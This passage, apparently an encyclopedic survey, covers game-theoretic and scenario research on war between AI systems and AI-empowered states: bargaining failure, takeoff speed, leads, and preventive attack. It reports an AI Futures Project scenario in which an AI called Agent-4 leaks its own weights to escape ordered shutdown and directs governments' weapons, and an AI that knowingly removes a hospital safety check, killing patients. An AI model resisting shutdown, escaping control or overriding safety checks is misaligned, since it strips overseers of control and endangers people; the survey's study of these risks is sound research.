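# War between AI systems and AI-empowered powers

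## What a war between AI powers would be

A war between AI powers is a large-scale violent conflict among actors whose strength depends on advanced artificial intelligence. An AI power may be an AI system acting for itself, or a state, firm or faction that commands AI systems. They might fight over territory, energy, computing hardware or control over the long-term future. No such war has taken place, so researchers study the possibility through game-theoretic models, analogies to past wars, written scenarios and role-play exercises. A model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions will hold. A written scenario can show only that a chain of events is internally consistent.

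In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal. The AI side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation or government of dissimilar AI systems, provided that it can act collectively and command enough resources to rival a human state. This definition includes civil wars, which he notes account for most wars and most casualties today. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that the literature on AI and conflict deals almost entirely with great powers. It examines whether civil and proxy wars could make a great-power war more likely or worsen a loss of control over AI.

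### Who is fighting, and for what

In the purest case, AI systems fight for goals of their own. Two systems from different developers might, for instance, need the same power stations and chips for incompatible projects. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that two systems could fight even if both were aligned, meaning that they pursued the goals their designers intended, and neither wished humans any harm. They could fight over slight differences in their goals or over a fixed stock of resources. The paper leaves this conjecture to future research.

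States or firms may also fight each other with AI that obeys them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a country that attacks an adversary it sees as close to building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The dispute in such a war is between humans, though AI provides weapons and raises the stakes. Making the AI more obedient would not remove the motive to fight.

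Alliances between AIs and governments are harder to interpret. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States orders the shutdown of an AI called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Agent-4 leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen of them refuse American inspections and start to run it, and many put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles. The governments want protection from American dominance, while Agent-4 wants computing power, weapons and a way to achieve its own goals. When an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Agent-4 are both behind the attack but have different war aims.

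Threats and offers only work on whoever makes the decisions, so it matters a great deal whether a government or an AI system is making them. A government could lose its cities, but an AI system with copies in many countries may not care about the cities of its host. In the scenario, the American AI advises a settlement partly because the hostile systems lack a human leader's fear of retaliation.

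### Competition, accident and takeover

Rivalry without violence can do serious harm, but it is not war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and AI and shows that a peaceful agreement acceptable to both can leave humans worse off than before AI existed. An AI that no longer needed human labour could outbid people for land, energy and materials. Humans could therefore fare badly even if war is unlikely.

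Accidents fall outside the definition too. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an AI system updating a hospital network's medicine-dispensing software removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. The system notices the danger and goes ahead anyway, which makes the case worse than an ordinary bug, but it has no opponent and is not contesting anything.

A takeover by a single AI system may be violent without being a war, if nobody is able to resist. Goldstein leaves systems dramatically stronger than humanity out of his analysis for this reason. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less and less by fighting, until strategic models are no more useful than they would be for analysing people who step on ant-hills. Whether a takeover attempt is a war is a matter of degree, but one opposed by another AI power, or by states that can still hurt the attacker,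 is a war in the full sense.

### One dominant power or several

Whether anyone can resist depends largely on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years, though usage varies. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, reserves "fast" for days or even hours. The chapter also distinguishes speed from continuity, because progress can be very quick and still follow a trend that rivals foresee, or slow on average with sudden jumps.

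A takeoff leads to a unipolar world if one actor can override all the others, and to a multipolar world if several can resist one another. A decisive strategic advantage would make the world unipolar. It is a lead in technology and resources large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. War between AI powers would therefore happen in a multipolar world, or while a multipolar world is becoming unipolar. Technological maturity is the state in which someone has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. After that, no new invention can upset the balance of power, although a rival may still grow by acquiring more matter and energy.

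The best-known account of a single dominant AI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage during a fast takeoff and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. The economist Robin Hanson had already disputed that picture in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing that advances in AI would come from many contributors and spread among them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a slower takeoff, which, according to CeSIA, he likened to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. CeSIA adds that sudden technological jumps have been rare, which some researchers take as evidence for continuous progress.

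It is still disputed whether one AI power would gain a decisive lead over its rivals. In the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, one company dominated the American race. In its 2026 scenario, two competitors are one month behind the leader, because several companies looked close at the start of that year. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will then gain a decisive strategic advantage, though this is a personal judgement not based on a calculation.

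### Why rivals usually have something better than war

Conflicting aims alone do not explain a war. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome the war would have produced. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement.

Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, and the winner would take the rest. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the first power and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the second. The first power does better than war with any peaceful share above 0.48. The second does better with any share above 0.32, which leaves less than 0.68 for the first. Both therefore prefer peace if the first power gets between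 0.48 and 0.68, and this is the bargaining range.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this form of the model. If *p* is the first side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys, the bargaining range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (Goldstein mistakenly gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the value of war to the second side.) The width of the range is *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and war would destroy half the prize, the range runs from 0.30 to 0.80.

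A dissatisfied power will not necessarily attack. If the first power holds only 0.40 of the prize today, it prefers war, from which it expects 0.48. But the second power can raise the first power's share to 0.48 and keep 0.52, well above the 0.32 it could expect from fighting. Powell shows that the threatened side always prefers such a concession when fighting is costly, both sides have full information and the deal will hold.

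The powers may still fail to reach a deal within the range for three standard reasons. First, each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Second, the powers may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break a deal that both want today. Third, the stakes may be indivisible, meaning that the parties cannot divide them finely enough for any division to fall inside the range.

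If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the two sides cannot find a settlement they both prefer to war once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. Fearon recounts that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance, so the estimates added up to about 1.5. Japan could not correct Russia's error, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. AI powers may face a similar difficulty, since satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

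Commitment is probably the harder problem. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier treaty, because by definition nobody could punish it. A rival who foresees this may consider a preventive attack, one made now because the other side will be stronger later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is a little more hopeful about whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries. It judges such a promise difficult but perhaps feasible when adversaries feel sure that America will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. It considers it more realistic that adversaries would be uncertain about this, and expects reassurance to be much more effective in that case.

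Indivisibility looks like the weakest of the three explanations. Fearon notes that rivals can add side-payments or draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, and Powell treats the remaining difficulty as a commitment problem, since the loser would have to abide by the result. Powell also adds the cost of staying armed, which the simple model leaves out. Peace may require both sides to stay armed indefinitely, and a state may prefer one war to that permanent expense.

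### The nearest application: AI against humanity

Goldstein's paper comes closest to applying this model to a war fought by an AI, although the AI's opponent is humanity and not another AI. He considers only systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and argues that bargaining would fail unusually often.

Bargaining to avoid a war would be hard partly because neither side could easily judge who would win. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons such as germs may not work on machines. Humans who think of AI as a docile tool might be certain they would win, which would leave nothing to bargain over. The balance of power would also shift quickly as AI systems improved, and some obvious compromises would shift it too. The terms of the next negotiation would change if an AI became weaker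 by accepting an off-switch, or stronger because humans let it improve itself.

His remaining argument is about how a war might stay limited once it has begun. He scores the outcome at 0.4 for each side if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Human enemies have settled on restraint through focal points, which are conspicuous lines such as a shoreline or the first use of nuclear weapons. An AI side may have no civilians, cities or territory for its enemy to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

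How much of this applies to a war between AI powers depends on who they are. Two states with obedient AI still have borders, and populations that can be held hostage, so the argument that focal points are missing is much weaker for them. Two AI systems of similar design might understand each other better than either understands humans. But rapid shifts of power would be a problem for every pairing.

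Readers who commented on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* disputed its assumptions. One doubted that a unified AI party would face a unified human one. Goldstein answers that some group of AI systems need only act together well enough to rival states. Another denied that "human level" covers a wide range of ability. This objection is more serious, because if systems pass through that range in a few weeks, there may be very little time in which both sides are strong enough to bargain.

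### What the risk depends on

Takeoff speed and the leading AI project's lead time over the next one affect how many powers there are and how fast *p* changes while they negotiate. The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop it, and it affects both the temptation to strike first and the burden of staying armed. With more independent actors, more parties must agree on a division. The destructiveness of the war sets *d*, but *d* only deters those who bear the loss, and in a mixed alliance the AI's hosts may bear most of it. The hardest quantity to estimate is how well the powers can verify one another's strength and bind themselves to a deal, whether by inspection, treaty or merger.

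## How takeoff speed and the leader's lead set the number of AI powers

The number of AI powers depends on how far the first project can get before the next one catches up. A six-month lead could mean a slightly better product or an overwhelming advantage, depending on how fast AI is improving. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the arguments here rest on arithmetic, historical analogy and simple models.

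### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one started six months earlier. The follower always has the capability that the leader had six months before. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. In general, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is the lead and *d* is the doubling time.

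In a takeoff the doubling time keeps falling, so the ratio grows even if the time gap between the projects stays the same. In an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to finish. A rival six months behind is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes.

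In an online discussion of his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought guessed how much a six-month lead would matter in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. The leading project would have about a million times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That implies a doubling about every nine days. He compared the advantage to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. The estimate is rough and based on a fictional scenario, but it shows why people who expect a fast takeoff worry about leads that look small today.

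### Whether a slow takeoff also favours one power

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could pull decisively ahead even if progress were gradual. He accepted Christiano's comparison with an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated that a lead of about thirty years would have been enough to conquer the world during the original one. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of defeating the world of 1910, and he noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. He put the chance that a single project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to, at 30% or more.

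In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which many people had argued no project could do. Each project publishes or hoards its discoveries, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose the public pool holds 1,000 ideas, the leader hoards 100 and the runner-up hoards 50. The leader works with 1,100 ideas and the runner-up with 1,050, even if the world as a whole discovers far more than either. If projects with more ideas make discoveries faster, the gap widens.

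Hoarding works only if the ideas stay secret. They can escape through leaks, spies and selling products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo expected none of these to speed up 10 to 100 times, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also didn't expect much pressure to sell early, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year with its parent company's support. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project.

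Rivals might also pool their research and shut the leader out. He doubted they could do this easily, since AI progress depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face. Even if they succeeded, their coalition would be one more project that might gain a decisive advantage.

One step in the argument overstates the leader's advantage. In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks cut the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches his thirty-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

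He later found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the runner-up lacks, and the runner-up gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. If general progress then speeds up tenfold and the gap stays at 100 ideas, the runner-up closes it in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need a lead of 1,000 ideas.

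He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If no project shares anything, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind blowing on both cars provided most of the acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

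Even after the correction, Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could keep it, and that leads of this size are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. Christiano agreed that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a smaller entity such as a company could. Kokotajlo was thinking of a company that captures its government through lobbying and other political means. Such a company would not need to beat the state in a war, so the number of AI powers could fall without any fighting between them.

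The dispute about leaks resumed in 2025 in the discussion of the Forethought essay. Kokotajlo argued that if one country progressed at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still take months or years to dissect and copy its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues. The two were making different assumptions about the rivals' AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might run almost 100 times faster if the copiers had comparable AI, but he expected that most countries would not have it in time.

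### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the number of surviving powers as the result of a race between an attack and a defense. Their draft paper considers two AI systems that seek power and act on their own. It uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it acts autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defense.
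- Lag (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time (DT) is how long a system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and put in place a defense.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense in place, and always fails against a rival that has one.

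If the leader's takeoff begins on day 0, it ends on day TT and the attack lands on day TT + AT. The laggard's takeoff begins on day LT and ends on day LT + TT, so its defense is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The attack lands first if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

TT appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT.

One power prevails when this holds, and both survive when AT is greater than LT + DT. The table shows two cases, each with a takeoff of 60 days.

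| AT | DT | LT | Attack lands | Defense ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 3 days | day 70 | day 68 | both survive |
| 10 days | 5 days | 30 days | day 70 | day 95 | the leader prevails |

If takeoff lasted 600 days, every date in the table would be 540 days later, but the results would be the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time has no causal effect on whether one or several powers emerge.

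The leader wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the attack lands before the laggard has finished its takeoff. The leader also wins if defense takes longer than attack, however short the lag. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the sum of the lag and the defense time.

The same inequality gives the leader's probability of winning when the times are uncertain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attack and defense times of days, and a defense that takes about half as long as an attack. This person might assign a probability of 0.92 to the orderings in which the leader is certain to win. The leader may also win in the remaining cases, where attack takes longer than both the lag and the defense, so 0.92 is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning. For a closer contest, suppose the times are independent and normally distributed, with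 an attack time of 10 days (standard deviation 2), a defense time of 5 days (standard deviation 1) and a lag of 8 days (standard deviation 4). The lag plus the defense time minus the attack time then averages 3 days, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the leader prevails with a probability of about 74%.

No one has measured an attack time or a defense time of this kind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue only provisionally that the leader's two conditions for winning are fairly likely to be met, and they rely on an analogy with cybersecurity for defense times.

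### When each side can choose

In the simplest model the leader attacks and the laggard defends automatically. A more realistic version keeps these roles fixed but lets each side act only if it expects to gain. Let *p* be the leader's estimated chance of success, *V* the value of victory, *N* the value of leaving the rival alone and *F* the value of a failed attack. The leader attacks if

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently *p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*).

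With *V* = 1, *N* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.3, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 29%. If retaliation and lost trade lower *F* to −1, it needs a chance above 75%. If failure is no worse than restraint, it attacks at any chance of success. The laggard almost always defends, because being attacked without a defense is disastrous and building one takes relatively few resources.

In the variable-roles version, the laggard may also attack and the leader may defend. The laggard's attack lands on day LT + TT + AT and the leader's defense is ready on day TT + DT, so the attack succeeds against a leader that defends only if AT + LT < DT. This means the lag now hurts the attacker. With AT at 10 days, DT at 5 and LT at 3, the laggard cannot win, because 13 is not less than 5. With AT at 5 and DT at 10, it could, because 8 is less than 10. But in that case a leader that chose to attack would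 strike three days before the laggard, so attacking makes sense for the laggard only if it is fairly sure that the leader will not attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the additional choices change little. They expect the leader to attack, because even a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defense would. That comparison depends on their assumption that the two systems interact only once. If the contest continued, the leader would face a rival with a completed defense and a strong reason to retaliate.

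Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. A system that may be behind has a lower chance of winning if it attacks and a higher chance of being destroyed if it neglects its defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several powers would be safer for humans than one, therefore suggest limiting what AI systems know about their rivals' progress. Fearon's account of war would favor sharing that information, since it treats private information as one reason bargaining fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that shared information prevents war only when the sides can make a deal and keep it, and they assume AI systems can't.

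### Whether takeoff speed really cancels out

TT cancels out only if changing it leaves the other three times the same. That is unlikely, because the abilities that shorten a takeoff would probably also speed up planning, coding and building. In the earlier case where both powers survive, AT is 10 days, DT is 5 and LT is 3. If a faster takeoff produces systems that work five times as quickly, but the rival project still starts three days later, AT falls to 2 days and DT to 1. Since 2 is less than 3 + 1, only the leader survives.

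If attack and defense both become *s* times faster while the lag stays the same, the attack succeeds when AT/*s* < LT + DT/*s*. Multiplying by *s* gives

AT − DT < *s* × LT.

Speeding up both sides by a factor of *s* has the same effect as making the lag *s* times longer. In the example, AT − DT is 5 days and the lag is 3 days, so the result reverses when *s* exceeds 1.67.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same mechanism in a policy proposal, although they do not apply it to takeoff speed. With AT at 100, DT at 50 and LT at 51, the leader just wins because AT is less than DT plus LT (101). They propose limiting both systems' access to resources, so that attack and defense take 50% longer. AT then rises to 150 and DT to 75, while LT stays at 51. Both powers survive because AT now exceeds DT plus LT (126). A faster takeoff would shorten AT and DT instead, which would favor the leader.

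The cancellation would still hold if the lag shrank in proportion. This might happen if AI systems copied one another's work as fast as they produced their own, as Davidson expects when rivals have comparable systems. But a lag set by human events, such as the date a company began a training run, would not shrink.

Takeoff times may also differ between the two systems. If the leader needs 60 days and the laggard, copying the leader's methods, needs only 40, the laggard makes up 20 days of its lag. If the laggard's developers spend extra time on safety, it falls further behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that alignment might cause such a delay, and their model can include it by giving each system its own TT.

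The assumption that attacks either always or never succeed leaves out intermediate chances of success, which a contest success function allows for. This is a formula that turns each side's investment in a conflict into its chance of winning. In one common form, the leader wins with probability *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the leader's and the rival's resources and *m* measures how much an advantage counts. With *m* = 1, a leader six months ahead wins 59% of the time if capability doubles yearly, 80% if it doubles every three months and over 98% if it doubles monthly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of the takeoff matters once outcomes are probabilistic. Their result is best read as covering one narrow case, and a faster takeoff probably does favour the leader.

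### Bargaining and the leader's other options

The model assumes that the two powers cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that AI systems would have private information and could not make binding commitments. The laggard would have no reason to hand over resources, because doing so would make it easier for the leader to attack later. A reader of the draft objected that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break. The two powers would then act as one, pursuing a compromise between their goals. If such commitments are possible, the inequality shows only what the leader could do by force, and thus how strong its bargaining position would be.

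The same reader thought that more realistic models would increasingly favour the leader, which can use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack, such as making the lag longer. Kokotajlo expects a project that foresees a rival catching up in six months to spend part of that time slowing the rival down, through weapons or political manoeuvres. He finds one such manoeuvre all too plausible: a call to merge the country's computing power into one national project to beat China, with the leading company's managers or AI systems effectively in charge. The leader could gain its rivals' chips this way without attacking anyone.

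The laggard's human engineers can also find and repair weaknesses in its systems before a takeoff begins, which shortens DT. States also enter the period with armies, police and nuclear weapons, which they didn't need AI to build. The model fits two AI systems fighting over computer networks better than it fits two governments, and its designers say cybersecurity strongly influenced their thinking.

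### Present gaps, theft and computing power

Today's leading developers are months apart. In August 2025 Davidson took the recent trend to be a three-month lead of one American company over the next. European developers trail the frontier by six to twelve months. The gap between public releases may be smaller or larger than the true gap, because a company can keep its best system for internal use. Kokotajlo expected the leaders to "go quiet" as a takeoff approached.

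How much a lead of a few months matters depends on AT, the time an attack takes. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, if an attack takes ten days, a one-month lead is more than enough to win. If an attack requires factories, robots and weapons that take two years to build, a three-month lead decides the outcome only if the defense also takes almost two years. Evidence that the AI market is competitive therefore does not show that several powers would survive a takeoff.

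Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that the narrow gaps are a reason to expect several powers. He adds that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that physical limits slow hardware expansion. Both would reduce the advantage of a given lead. They would matter more if a takeoff needed many new chips than if better software could drive it on existing ones.

Theft can shorten a lag much faster than research can, because a rival that steals a model's weights doesn't have to repeat the training. With AT at 10 days, DT at 5 and LT at 30, the theft would have to cut the lag below 5 days to save the laggard. If defense took longer than attack, even removing the whole lag would not be enough. A developer that publishes its weights shortens the lag for everyone at once, down to the time between the model's completion and its release.

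Stealing the leader's technology may become harder just when it would help rivals most. Kokotajlo argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets and no human spies can join the team. He also expects the leader's AI to be much better at stopping cyberattacks by weaker rivals. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but thinks they account for a small part of the spread of technology. His essay notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement and its graph of how performance rose with computing time were enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a system they pay to use, and the leader would have to give up sales to prevent this.

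A stolen model is of little use without chips to run it, and two powers with identical weights are unequal if one can run ten times as many copies. With less computing power, a lead is also harder to keep. To show that a small country could outgrow the world, Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's computing power, and the United States with more than ten times as much. He dropped the example because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. Europe, which hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, would have the same difficulty.

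Computing power also links the date of a takeoff to the number of powers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that if developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, the takeoff will probably depend mainly on better software. Because software can improve quickly, one company or government would be more likely to gain a decisive advantage, and the leader would very likely be American. A takeoff that began around 2045 would probably be slower and depend more on making chips. In that case, the note gives the United States and China about equal chances of leading, partly because China may be better at expanding industrial production. The mechanism is plausible because automated research can rewrite an algorithm much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

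### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need to attack at all. Forethought asks whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by growing. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. But if AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output, and its growth rate rises with its size. The essay represents this with the equation

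*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, its share is 86%. When it has grown 25-fold, the share is 93%. Most economists, as the essay acknowledges, do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly, and without acceleration the argument fails.

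The first condition for a leader to outgrow the rest of the world is that it produces more than half of world output. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a country with 25% of world output, roughly the American share, would fall behind if the other 75% traded among themselves. Forethought estimates that the United States would reach about 70% if AI raised its position as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

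No country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on specialised firms in several countries. If the leading country suddenly stopped trading, everyone's output might fall to a third of its previous level. Forethought thinks a leader could accept that loss if growth had become so fast that it would recover within weeks or months. It also suggests that the leader could separate gradually instead. A bloc of several countries would also have to worry that some of its members could later turn on the others. Once 51 members of a group of 100 have outgrown the other 49, a majority of the 51 could outgrow the rest in the same way. A shared ideology or a strong central government might prevent that.

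Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. American AI would be most profitable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. An AI company might direct German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, a government would have to forbid its companies from making their most profitable sales. He thinks such a ban is most likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

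A single company would find it harder. The essay supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of productive equipment and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment doubled itself every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. Davidson bet against this because he estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AI reaches human level. He later decided that the relevant period starts after software has improved much further, when doubling might be faster. In the discussion, he called the idea more plausible than he had thought but still unlikely.

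RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) tests a related question by simulating a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology quality, deployment and hardware, and in some versions capital. Better technology leads to wider deployment, deployment generates experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Across many combinations of assumptions, the follower catches up when technology spreads easily or investment adjusts slowly, but even a modest initial lead grows into extreme dominance when the feedback exceeds certain thresholds.

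One power can become dominant without AI that improves itself, so a slow takeoff does not guarantee several powers. RAND also finds that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models only two blocs, without alliances or third parties, and its results are not calibrated forecasts. Both patterns follow from reasonable assumptions, but the results do not establish which is more likely.

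Economic dominance may not give a state control over its rivals. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. As long as a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second-strike capability), it can do terrible damage to a much richer enemy. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but answered that such a large economic lead would eventually give the leader the technology to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Until then, the weaker state would remain an independent power, but it would know that it was losing its ability to resist.

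## Why a fast takeoff tempts the trailing power to strike

A fast takeoff makes the commitment problem worse, because a leader that makes concessions to its rival to keep the peace may become strong enough to withdraw them within months. Strategists have studied this problem with formal models and comparisons to the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they disagree sharply about how dangerous it is.

### How speed defeats a deal

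The earlier bargaining example treated the prize as something the powers divide once. Powell's model also covers a prize that yields benefits every year, such as territory or a share of the world's energy. Let the whole prize be worth 1 a year, and let both sides value a benefit that comes a year later at δ = 0.95 of its present worth. Owning everything forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, or twenty years' worth of the whole prize. War destroys a fraction *d* = 0.2 of that value, and the winner keeps the rest for good. If the trailing power has a chance *p* of winning, war now is worth

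*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) = 16*p*.

With an even chance of winning, that comes to 8.

Next year the trailing power's chance will be lower, at *p*′. To keep the peace, the leader can offer at most the whole of this year's prize, because it cannot bind itself to any later division. From next year on, the trailing power can count only on what it could then get by fighting. It therefore attacks now if

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ*p*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ).

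If the trailing power's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in one year, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.95 × 1.6 = 2.5, so it strongly prefers war, which is worth 8. If its chance falls by only 0.02, to 0.48, the right-hand side is 8.3 and it prefers peace. At that pace it takes twenty years to lose the same 0.4, and it prefers peace in every one of them, so the same total shift of power leads to war only when it happens in one year.

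The formula assumes that the leader will drive the hardest possible bargain next year. A more generous leader might offer more, but will not accept less than it could get by fighting. When the trailing power's chance of winning is 0.1, the leader could get 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 by fighting, which leaves at most 5.6 of the 20 for the trailing power. The table gives the value of peace to the trailing power under the hardest and the most generous bargains.

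| Chance of winning next year | War now | Peace, harshest terms later | Peace, kindest terms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.30 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.48 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

A fall to 0.10 leads to war even on the most generous terms. On the harshest terms, a fall of about 4 percentage points in a year is enough to cause war. For falls between about 4 and 29 points, the outcome depends on how the trailing power expects the leader to treat it.

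A takeoff lasting weeks makes the problem worse because the leader has less time to make concessions. If the whole fall to 0.10 happens within a month, the leader can hand over only a month's worth of the prize, and peace on the harshest terms is worth less than 1.7. The leader could do better by giving the rival something that lasts, such as chips or a share in its project, because this would keep the rival's future chances higher.

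The calculation also assumes that both sides know when the shift will come and how large it will be, that one war settles the contest permanently, and that nothing less destructive than war can stop the leader. It assumes too that war destroys 20% of the prize. If war destroyed more than about 26%, the most generous terms would prevent it even when the chance falls to 0.10. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, which is a good reason not to read the example as a forecast.

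### When a state would consider a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their RAND framework has four variables:

- the nature of the expected shift in the balance of power
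- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
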